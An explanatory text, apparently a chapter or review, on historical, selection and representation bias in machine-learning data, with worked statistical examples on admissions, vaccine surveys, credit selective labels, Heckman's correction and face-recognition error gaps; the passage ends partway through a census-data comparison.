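The objection is still partly right, because saying that data "are biased" suggests that someone collected them badly and could collect them better. With historical bias, making the data less biased by a moral standard can make them less accurate. Suresh and Guttag suggest over-sampling or under-sampling some cases so that the sample no longer reflects the unjust pattern. A developer who over-samples to raise the share of women in a set of pictures of chief executives from 5% to 50% would have to count each woman's picture 19 times. Calling the problem "unfairness" would avoid the misleading suggestion, but the developer would still have to decide whether to adjust the sample.

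### Two assumptions about group differences

The first premise, that the data match the world, is often impossible to check because the quantity of interest is a construct that cannot be observed directly. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that anyone who designs a fair procedure has to rely on an assumption instead. They distinguish a construct space, which contains people's true characteristics relevant to the decision, an observed space, which contains their records, and a decision space, which contains the outcomes. Each space has a measure of the distance between two people. They call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions.

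One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get". It says that records preserve the real differences between people, up to a small error ε. If d is the real distance between persons p and q, and d′ is the distance between their records p′ and q′, then for every pair

|d(p, q) − d′(p′, q′)| ≤ ε

The alternative is "we're all equal", which says that groups hardly differ in the construct space, whatever their records show. For any two groups G₁ and G₂,

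W(G₁, G₂) < ε

where W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses simpler versions without the ε, in which the records are exactly right or the groups exactly the same.

College admissions, the running example in Friedler and colleagues, show why the choice matters. Suppose applicants from rich districts average 1,100 on an entrance test and applicants from poor districts average 1,000. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. A cut-off of 1,100 admits 50% of applicants from rich districts and 16% of those from poor districts.

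If applicants' records accurately reflect their ability, the college has no reason to object to these rates, because it treats applicants with similar records similarly. Any yes-or-no decision still treats some nearly equal applicants differently, such as those who score 1,099 and 1,100, and Friedler and colleagues prove that no such procedure can be perfectly fair in their sense. If the two groups are in fact equally able, the same cut-off rejects many applicants from poor districts who are as good as the applicants it admits from rich ones. In that case, the college could lower the cut-off for poor districts to 1,000 and admit half of each group.

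Each policy does harm if its assumption is false. Equal admission rates prevent discrimination if the groups are equal. If they are not, the college turns away an applicant from a rich district who scored 1,090 and accepts a less prepared one from a poor district who scored 1,010. The scores alone cannot show which assumption is true. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes the model's central distinction as one between observed spaces, which are knowable, and construct spaces, which are not. Outside evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, worked differently for African American candidates, which casts doubt on taking those scores at face value.

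Historical bias does not fit neatly under either assumption. It requires accurate records, as the first assumption does, but it also treats the gap as something the college should not simply act on. Friedler and colleagues make room for this with a second reading of "we're all equal". On this reading the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control, such as bad schools, and the college should treat them as if they did not. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the diagnosis is different:

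| View of the 100-point gap | Are the scores accurate? | Is the gap a bias? |
|---|---|---|
| It is real, and the college may act on it | Yes | No |
| The test understates how well prepared poor applicants are | No | Yes, measurement bias |
| It is real, but unequal schooling caused it and the college should not hold it against applicants | Yes | Yes, historical bias |

The diagnosis also depends on which construct the college chooses. The scores may measure preparation at 18 accurately but are a poor measure of potential at birth. If the college wants to admit on potential at birth, the effect of bad schooling moves from the third row to the second. Friedler and colleagues connect this to the work of John Roemer, who held that people should answer for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. People who disagree about admissions can therefore be disagreeing about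 the age at which society should stop compensating for unequal circumstances.

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) separates these stages by adding a "potential space" before the construct space. The paper calls the change from people's potential to their actual abilities "life's bias", and argues that it can be just or unjust. Suppose children in a fishing village and a farming village have the same aptitudes, and each group grows up skilled at the local trade. A fishing company will find more qualified applicants in the first village, but few people would call that difference an injustice. To show that a gap between groups is historical bias, one therefore has to argue that the way it arose was wrong, even if the groups began with equal potential.

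### Other meanings of the term

Writers outside this debate often use "historical bias" differently. In the NIST glossary, Schwartz and colleagues define it as long-standing biases that society has encoded over time, and distinguish it from bias in the writing of history. Their example is the tendency to see the world from a Western or European point of view. That is a fault in how people describe the world, so it seems closer to the meaning they exclude. A dataset with this fault could fail the first premise, because it may leave out or misdescribe much of the world.

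Baumann describes historical biases encoded in past decisions. If a loan officer refused creditworthy applicants out of prejudice, a model trained on those refusals as measures of creditworthiness learns from wrong labels. Suresh and Guttag would call this measurement bias, although the prejudice is historical in the ordinary sense.

*Responsible AI for Earth Observation* (Ghamisi, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI methods for satellite and other environmental data, changes the meaning of historical bias the most. It follows Suresh and Guttag's list of six biases, but attributes historical bias to the fact that data record past events while the world may change. For example, a weather model trained on past records may perform badly once extreme events become more common. This meaning involves no injustice, and the only standard is accuracy about the future. Suresh and Guttag classify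 outdated data under representation bias.

The CEO example concerned the present, although the name "historical bias" and the phrase "as it is or was" in the original definition both suggest outdated data. If the share of women among chief executives doubled to 10%, a search engine that still showed 5% would have historical bias in Ghamisi and colleagues' sense, and an update would remove it. The updated results would be accurate, but anyone who thought 10% unjust could still object to them on Suresh and Guttag's grounds.

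## Selection bias: which cases enter the data

Selection bias is error caused when entry into the data depends on the quantities studied. As with historical bias, every record can be accurate, but here the data are misleading because of which cases are missing. The error enters the pipeline at s, the sampling step.

Selection bias has two meanings. Survey statisticians use the term when a sample differs from the population in the quantity they want to measure, so that an average or percentage comes out wrong. In causal inference, the study of what causes what, it usually refers to a false association between two things that both affect who gets into the data. For example, in hospital records, one disease can appear to protect against an unrelated one because both lead to admission.

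### How cases go missing

A survey can miss people at several stages. Coverage bias arises when the list researchers sample from leaves out part of the population. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Self-selection bias arises when people decide for themselves whether to take part, as in an open online poll.

All three can affect the same survey. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) examined a COVID-19 survey that recruited through Facebook in India. Only 40% of Indian adults were active Facebook users in 2021, and 76% of those users were men. Even after the survey's adjustments, 74% of respondents had at least a college education, compared with 13% of adults in the census. People worried about the virus may also have been more willing to answer questions about it.

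Survivorship bias arises when the data contain only the cases that lasted. Suppose 80 of 100 investment funds are still open after ten years and returned 6% a year on average, while the 20 that closed had lost 4% a year. A list of today's funds shows an average of 6%, but the average for all 100 was 4%.

A missing group distorts an average only if it differs in the quantity being averaged. A poll that reaches too few left-handed people will still predict an election well if they vote like everybody else. Random sampling prevents selection bias because a person's chance of entering the sample does not depend on their answer. However, as Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Representation Bias in Data*, it does not give a small group more cases than its share of the population.

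### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng expressed this dependence between entry and answer as an exact formula. Suppose a population has N people and a dataset contains n of them, a fraction f = n/N. Let R equal 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

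where ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between R and the quantity of interest, and σ is that quantity's standard deviation.

The formula follows from writing the sample average as the population average of R times the quantity, divided by f. Subtracting the population average leaves the covariance of R and the quantity, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The formula holds however people came to be in the data, provided the recorded values are true.

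A tiny correlation can do great damage. From a large survey of American voters in 2016, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump, which means that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to be recorded as such. Suppose a poll with the same correlation reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. The second term is √(0.99/0.01) = 9.95, and σ is about 0.5, so

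error = −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = −0.025

The poll would put Trump's support 2.5 percentage points too low, which is the typical error of a random sample of only 400 people. Yet the usual formula would give the larger poll a margin of error below a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the paradox to error bars that include sampling error but not bias.

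The size of the population can matter too. A random poll of 1,000 works as well for a country as for a town, because ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But if people's own behaviour fixes ρ, the error is about ρ√N times the standard error of a random sample of the same size. With ρ at 0.005, that is 5 times for a state with a million voters and 76 times for the country's 230 million. In the 2016 data, the true result tended to fall further outside the usual 95% interval in states with more voters.

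Meng began with a government agency's question about whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of the population. If ρ is 0.005, the records give an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 160,000 people would. A 5% random sample of American voters would contain 11.5 million people and be far more accurate, although few real surveys get an answer from everyone they select.

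### The vaccine surveys

Analysts can rarely calculate ρ, because doing so requires the true population average. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with those counts in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021).

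| Survey | Typical number of responses | Recruitment | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households with contact details on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for people who had none | 4.2 points |

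The two large surveys overestimated vaccination. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and missed it. The Facebook survey's error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of about nine people, since (σ/error)² = (0.5/0.17)² ≈ 9. Bradley and colleagues likewise estimated that its effective sample size was below 10 in April.

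Part of the error came from having too few less-educated people in the sample. The Facebook survey adjusted its results for age and gender but not for education or race, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its adjusted sample, compared with 39% of adults. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. But education cannot explain all of the error, because the Census survey adjusted for both education and race and was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues also re-adjusted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data using only age and gender. The new estimate was two points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. Recruitment therefore seems to have mattered more than adjustment. However, two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the CDC figure, so a small sample does not guarantee quality.

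In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), designers of the Facebook survey, responded to an earlier version of the study. They objected that the survey was built to detect local outbreaks and trends, which it can do despite a bias that stays roughly constant. They also measured how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate. On 27 March the ranking was poor, but most adults were not yet eligible for a vaccine and the states hardly differed, so even a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By early May the rank correlation with CDC data had reached 0.8. They also pointed out that ρ reflects false answers as well as selection, because it is calculated from the total error.

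Bradley and colleagues reply that trends were biased too, since the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Yang and colleagues found that the survey's estimate of the change from one week to the next was typically wrong by only 0.7 points, while its estimate of the level was wrong by 12.8. But if the weekly errors all go in the same direction, they add up to nearly ten points over the 14 weeks studied. So although the survey was good at showing whether vaccination had sped up in a given week, it measured the total rise since February poorly.

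Comparisons between groups can also be accurate when a bias affects both groups equally. The survey's estimate of the gap in vaccination rates between men and women was off by about three points, while its estimate of the overall rate was off by 18. Yang and colleagues suggest that the survey could still be informative about this gap in India, which had no official figure for it, even though the survey overstated the overall vaccination rate there by 39 points.

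### False association through a common effect

In 1946 Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, showed that hospital data can create an association between unrelated diseases. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, and two independent diseases, A and B, each affect 10% of them. A clinic records only people who have at least one of the two.

| | Has B | Does not have B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
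| Has A | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Does not have A, in the town | 900 | 8,100 | 10% |
| Does not have A, in the clinic's records | 900 | 0 | 100% |

In the town, people with A are as likely to have B as people without it. Among the 1,900 people in the records, 10% of those with A have B, compared with 100% of those without A. A appears to protect against B only because people without A had to have B to enter the records.

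The effect is weaker but persists if entry is a matter of chance. If half of the people with each condition come to the clinic because of it, and 10% of people come for some other reason, then 14% of recorded patients with A have B, compared with 38% of those without A.

Statisticians call clinic attendance a collider here because arrows from two causes meet at it in a causal diagram. In 2004 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues argued that many separately named problems, including volunteer bias and loss of patients during a study, share this structure. In each, the analyst restricts the data to one value of a common effect of the exposure and the outcome, or of their causes. Confounding instead involves a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. An analyst can also create selection bias after collecting good data. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* gives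 the example of estimating how obesity affects mortality only among people with heart disease, which obesity may cause.

Haidong Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two meanings in 2022. Their type 1 selection bias comes from restricting the data to one level of a collider, as in Berkson's hospital. The estimated effect can then be wrong even for the people in the study. Type 2 comes from restricting the data to people in whom the effect is larger or smaller than in the whole population. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in young people and 5 points in old people, and only young people join the trial. The estimate of 20 points is correct for them, but the average effect in a population that is half young and half old is 12.5 points.

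Some epidemiologists want a wider definition of selection bias. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* argues that definitions based on how people enter a study overlook selection that has already happened in the population. For example, if an exposure kills the frailest people in middle age, a study of pensioners will compare the hardier survivors of the exposure with unexposed people, however well it recruits.

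A common remedy for both types is weighting, in which a person who had a one-in-four chance of entering the data counts as four people. The analyst has to know those chances. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, which simulated studies that use genes to investigate causes of disease, found that weighting with a wrong model of selection could do more harm than moderate selection bias. When the chances are unknown, an analyst can calculate the largest bias compatible with stated assumptions. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025) do this for the effect of eating breakfast on being overweight in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*.

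### Selective labels

In many decision systems, an institution's past decisions determine which outcomes it sees. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, and their main example was bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have returned to court. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, call the same problem survival bias when it occurs in lending.

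Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, and 10% of them default. Of the 500 it rejected, 40% would have defaulted. The default rate in the lender's records is 10%, but the rate among all applicants would have been (50 + 200)/1,000, or 25%. In Meng's identity, this corresponds to a ρ of −0.35, about 70 times as large as in the election survey, because the lender selects applicants by its own forecast of whether they will default.

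There is evidence that, in practice, accepted applicants differ greatly from applicants as a whole. Kreditech, a German online lender, once granted some loans without scoring the applicants. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as customers it had accepted in the normal way.

How much the lender can learn from approved loans depends on how it decided which to approve. If it used only recorded features, such as income and credit score, then rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with the same features. Statisticians call the rejected applicants' unobserved outcomes missing at random in this case. A model can then learn from the accepted applicants, as long as the lender accepted some people with each combination of features. If a loan officer also rejected people because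 of something not in the records, the rejected applicants differ from the accepted ones in a way that the lender cannot detect from the data.

Even in the easier case, the data may contain no outcomes for people similar to those who were rejected. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, examined 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, an American lending platform. The lowest credit score among funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applicants had lower scores, so the data contain no repayment records for borrowers with scores like theirs.

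Without further assumptions, the data give only a range. For the lender with 1,000 applicants, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 5%, if none of those rejected would have defaulted, to 55%, if all of them would have. In Bücker's data, 41,161 of the 223,102 loans that Lending Club funded defaulted, so the rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 90%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single estimates of a model's accuracy and fairness only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates ranges for the risk of extreme losses and identifies which further outcomes would narrow them most relative to the cost of collecting them.

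Selective labels also limit tests of fairness. A lender can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who would have repaid. But to compare how often creditworthy people in each group get a loan, it needs to know whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) fills in these missing outcomes with a second model's predictions, so the result depends on how accurate those predictions are.

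### When a model ranks patients backwards

When selective labels combine with a common effect, the resulting model may be worse than having no model. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the syndrome with an invasive test that they give to few patients. Some forms show clearly on an ECG, but others can occur when the ECG looks normal.

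An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose 10% of patients have a form of the disease that does not show on an ECG, and that this rate is the same for normal and abnormal ECGs. Another 30% of patients with an abnormal ECG have a form that does show. Doctors test everyone with an abnormal ECG, but they test patients with a normal ECG only if they have severe symptoms. In the normal group, 90% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it have such symptoms. Of every 1,000 patients with a normal ECG, doctors therefore test 90 who have the disease and 90 who do not. Half of the tested patients with a normal ECG are ill, compared with 40% of those with an abnormal one. A model trained on the tested patients, with only the ECG as input, would predict a higher risk for a normal ECG, even though the true rates among all patients are 10% for normal ECGs and 40% for abnormal ones.

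Schubert and colleagues trained three models on patients who had undergone the invasive test at an American hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770 for predicting which tested patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients who had an event tended to get lower risk scores than patients who did not.

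The two figures refer to different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients had the syndrome, and cardiac events can have other causes. But the choice of outcome cannot explain the whole reversal. On the same untested patients and outcome, a model trained to recognise blocked arteries, which show on an ECG, scored 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which often does not show, scored 0.310.

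Weighting did not solve the problem in the simulations when the weights depended only on the ECG. It worked when the weights were based on each patient's true chance of being tested, which depended on information the model did not have. Calculating that chance in a real hospital would require a record of everything that influenced the doctors' decisions to test.

### Heckman's correction and its relatives

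In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed a correction for selection that depends on unrecorded factors. It is often used to study women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who have jobs. Women who could earn more than most may be more likely to take a job, in which case the wages in the data overstate what women in general could earn.

Heckman's method has two equations. One describes selection: a woman works if zγ + u is greater than zero, where z contains recorded characteristics, γ their weights and u everything unrecorded. The other describes wages: y = xβ + e, where e again stands for unrecorded influences. If u and e are correlated, then among women who work

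average of y = xβ + c × λ(zγ)

where c is the correlation between u and e multiplied by the standard deviation of e. The function λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, is the height of the standard bell curve at zγ divided by the area to its left. It is large for people who were unlikely to be selected. For a woman with a 50% chance of working it is 0.80, and for one with a 90% chance it is 0.19. If c is €2 an hour, women of the first kind who do work earn €1.60 more than similar women in general could, and women of the second kind earn €0.39 more.

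The analyst first estimates each woman's chance of working, using data on women with and without jobs, and calculates λ. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of wages on x and λ, which removes the bias from β.

This works only if the analyst knows the characteristics of people who were not selected and models selection correctly. The standard version assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, which the data cannot fully confirm because e is never observed for women without jobs. In practice, the analyst also needs a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Researchers have used the number of young children, on the debatable assumption that it affects whether a woman works but not what an employer would pay her. Without such a variable, λ is almost a straight-line function of the characteristics already in the wage equation, and the regression can hardly separate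 their effects.

A newer approach needs a shadow variable, which predicts the outcome but has no influence of its own on selection. Bücker returned to a study he had co-authored of 9,780 applications to a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The study had used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this had almost no effect on acceptance, but it turned out to have almost no relation to default either. None of the study's 13 characteristics met both conditions, and neither did any of the six in the Lending Club data. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because lenders select applicants using whatever predicts repayment.

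Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test such corrections properly in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo (formerly Kreditech) had approved some loans at random. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on those loans. Heckman's two-step method raised it to 0.803 and weighting to 0.804. Their own method, which guesses the outcomes of selected rejected applicants and adds them to the training data, reached 0.817. Assuming that every rejected applicant would have defaulted lowered the AUC to 0.668.

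Heckman's method did better in simulations where staff overrode more than 20% of the automatic decisions for reasons not in the data, the situation it was designed for. Monedo's approvals were fully automated.

These gains in training are small, and Kozodoi and colleagues found larger ones in evaluation. In one simulation, a test on accepted applicants predicted that 1.4% of approved loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. To correct for this, they repeatedly drew possible outcomes for the rejected applicants from estimated default probabilities and averaged the results. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in predicting a model's AUC from 0.123 to 0.011.

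### Finding out the missing outcomes

A lenient decision-maker's cases can reveal some of the outcomes that a stricter one would have hidden. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar cases to a strict judge, who releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and a lenient one, who releases 90. Lakkaraju and colleagues would test an algorithm by removing the 20 defendants it rates most dangerous from the lenient judge's 90, then comparing how many of the remaining 70 commit an offence with how many of the strict judge's 70 do. The outcomes for the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained remain unknown.

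In medicine, a treatment decision can make a patient's outcome permanently unobservable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, asks experts to judge what would have happened to such patients. It evaluates models separately on these cases because the experts' judgements are informed guesses.

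A more direct option is for the lender to approve some applicants it would normally reject. This matters most if the lender keeps retraining its model on its own loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom have good outcomes. Each retraining on accepted cases then pushes the model towards the most extreme setting allowed, because the data never include a case that could contradict it.

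Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this kind of exploration on three real datasets. Approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Anyone judging by ordinary accuracy would have decided against exploration, even though it improved the quality of the model's rejections. If the lender with 500 rejected applicants approved 5% of them at random, it would make 25 extra loans, and about ten would default. The lender would estimate the default rate among rejected applicants at 40%, with a 95% interval from roughly 21% to 59%. That interval is too wide for setting a new cut-off, but it rules out the 10% default rate in the lender's own records.

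## Representation bias: too few cases of some kind

Representation bias occurs when a dataset has too few cases of some kind for a model to work well on them. It is easy to confuse with selection bias because both concern missing cases. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag distinguished them by comparing P, the true distribution of cases, with P̂, their distribution in the training data. They call any difference between P and P̂ selection bias. Representation bias requires only that P̂ contain too few examples of some kind. This can happen even when P̂ and P are identical, because a group that is small in the population will also be small in an accurate sample.

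Suppose a researcher draws a perfect random sample of 1,000 adults from a population in which 5% belong to a minority. The sample contains 50 members of the minority and 950 other people. The researcher wants to know how common some illness is, and the true rate is 30% in both groups. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p and a group of n people:

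- minority: √(0.3 × 0.7/50) = 6.5 percentage points
- everyone else: √(0.3 × 0.7/950) = 1.5 percentage points

In 95% of such samples, the majority estimate will fall between about 27% and 33%, but the minority estimate could be anywhere from 17% to 43%. Both estimates would average 30% over many samples, so neither is biased in the statistician's sense. The bias here is a departure from the standard that a system should work about as well for one group as for another.

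A random sample 19 times as large would contain 950 members of the minority and reduce the standard error for that group to 1.5 points. Selection bias does not shrink as the sample grows. The Facebook vaccine survey had thousands of respondents in every large group and still overestimated vaccination because of who chose to answer.

A small group has a further disadvantage when a model is trained on the data, because training usually minimises the average error over all the examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose a change to the model would cut the error rate from 40% to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of the examples, but raise it from 10% to 12% for everyone else. The average error would rise from 11.5% to 12.4%, so training would not favour the change. A larger random sample would not alter this, because the group would still make up about 5% of it.

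### Three routes to a shortage

In 2021 Suresh and Guttag described three ways in which a dataset can end up with too few cases.

| Route | Example | Also selection bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The target population differs from the use population | Developers collect data in Boston and use the model in Indianapolis, or in Boston 30 years later | No |
| The target population contains a small group | Pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 | No |
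| Sampling is limited or uneven | Records of an infectious disease cover only people ill enough for screening | Yes, if entry depends on what the model predicts |

Uneven sampling can leave too few cases of some kind even when it does not distort the average. A survey that recruits through a smartphone app may get the overall result right but reveal little about older people, because few of them took part.

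Shahbazi and colleagues count a mismatch between the target and use populations as selection bias, so they list two causes of representation bias instead of three. The three-way division is more useful for finding a remedy, because sampling Boston better won't add residents of Indianapolis to the data.

Shortages of cases get worse where groups overlap. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that a sample spread evenly across ages may still contain few pregnant people over 40. If 4% of pregnant adults are over 40, a sample with 50 pregnant people will include about two who are over 40. Data scientists can seldom prevent this, because they mostly work with "found data" that somebody else collected.

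### Photographs from a few countries

ImageNet and Open Images are two public collections of labelled photographs that developers have often used to train image classifiers. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, identified the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, and for a smaller share of ImageNet's 14 million. The United States supplied 32% of the located images in Open Images and 45% of those in ImageNet. China supplied 1% of each and India about 2%, although the two countries had more than a third of the world's people. (Suresh and Guttag quote the 45% as a share of all the images in ImageNet, but it describes only those that Shankar and colleagues could locate.)

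They then tested two publicly available classifiers, one trained on each collection. People in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with. Both classifiers were much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test images. The ImageNet classifier often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. In every case that Shankar and colleagues examined, the man's face influenced the label more than any other part of the picture, so unfamiliar clothing does not seem to explain the error.

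They also gathered web images from 15 countries. The Open Images classifier consistently recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia, but its confidence varied widely for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. It did about equally well across countries for some other labels.

The study probably understates the gap, because Shankar and colleagues found their test pictures with tools that rely on image classifiers, which may have missed the hardest cases. It also cannot show how much of the gap came from the shortage of images. Measuring that would require retraining the same classifier with more pictures from India or Ethiopia. Shankar and colleagues do not blame the makers of the collections, who built them for particular purposes. The problem arises when developers adopt such a collection for a population its makers did not have in mind.

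### Faces, from 2018 to 2026

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They first graded faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use for skin type, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the test collection IJB-A and 86.2% of another, Adience. They therefore built a new test set, roughly balanced by gender and skin type, from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

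Tests on the older collections had missed these failures, an example of evaluation bias. Buolamwini and Gebru tested finished products, so their results do not show why the programs failed. Suresh and Guttag think the likely cause was a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data.

Large gaps in error rates still appear in software that police use. In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published a test by the National Physical Laboratory of the face-search program for the Police National Database. The main measure was the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. At one of the less strict settings, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was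 9.9%, nearly 250 times the rate for white people.

These figures describe old software. The police were using a version that Cognitec released in 2020 and has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. How reassuring that is depends on how many searches the testers ran. If the true false positive rates were 1% for one group and 3% for another, and the testers ran 100 searches for each, the standard error of the difference would be about two percentage points, as large as the expected difference itself. The test would usually miss this threefold difference. A shortage of cases can therefore hide bias during testing as well as cause it during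 training.

A gap in error rates can have causes other than representation bias. Too few Black women in the training data could produce the police results, but so could badly exposed photographs. The database may also matter, since a false match is more likely when it holds many people who resemble the person in the photograph.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors, as of March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. Better training data might have prevented the false match, but an officer could also have prevented the arrest by comparing Woodruff with the footage.

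### What "representative" should mean

"Representative" has several meanings, so the usual advice to collect representative data is ambiguous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the term's history back to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed replacing full censuses with samples that were miniatures of the population. They note that "representation bias" can now mean at least two things, either that a sample is out of proportion to the population or that a model works worse for small groups even though the sample is in proportion. Some researchers therefore use "user-representative" for a dataset with equal numbers from every group of users, which is deliberately out of proportion to the population.

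A sample cannot match its population in every respect, because there are endless characteristics and combinations of characteristics. Often nobody knows the right proportions either. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that no one can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the population's distribution is unknown. For example, Suresh and Guttag give ImageNet's target population as "all natural images", for which no census exists.

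In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish reflection, where the sample matches the population's proportions, from coverage, where it includes every relevant kind of case in any proportion. They reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. More papers aimed for coverage (61% at one conference and 84% at the other) than for reflection (14% and 31%). Twelve papers asserted that their data were representative without giving a reason.

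Coverage is a weak requirement, since a single pregnant patient would satisfy it. A stricter one is to have enough cases from each group for equal accuracy, which may mean different numbers from each. Suppose an illness affects 50% of a minority and 10% of everyone else, the minority makes up 5% of the population, and a researcher can examine 1,000 people. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. To estimate the rate for the whole population, the researcher weights each group by its true share.

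| Aim | Minority / others in the sample | Error for the minority | Error for the others | Error for the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 / 950 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Equal numbers | 500 / 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Equal accuracy | 735 / 265 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The proportional sample is the best of the three for estimating the national rate and by far the worst for advising members of the minority. It suits a health ministry planning its total budget, but not a doctor who treats patients from both groups. For equal accuracy, the minority needs more than half of the sample because its rate, near 50%, is harder to estimate than the majority's, near 10%. There is usually no formula for how many cases a machine-learning model needs, so developers have to find out by measuring its errors for each group.

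### A test on census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared reflection and coverage on US Census Bureau data. They predicted the incomes of people in California from nine characteristics, including age, education and working hours, using training samples of 31,306 people. Some samples reflected the state's mix of age, sex and race. Others, built for coverage, were more likely to include people who resembled few others in the data.

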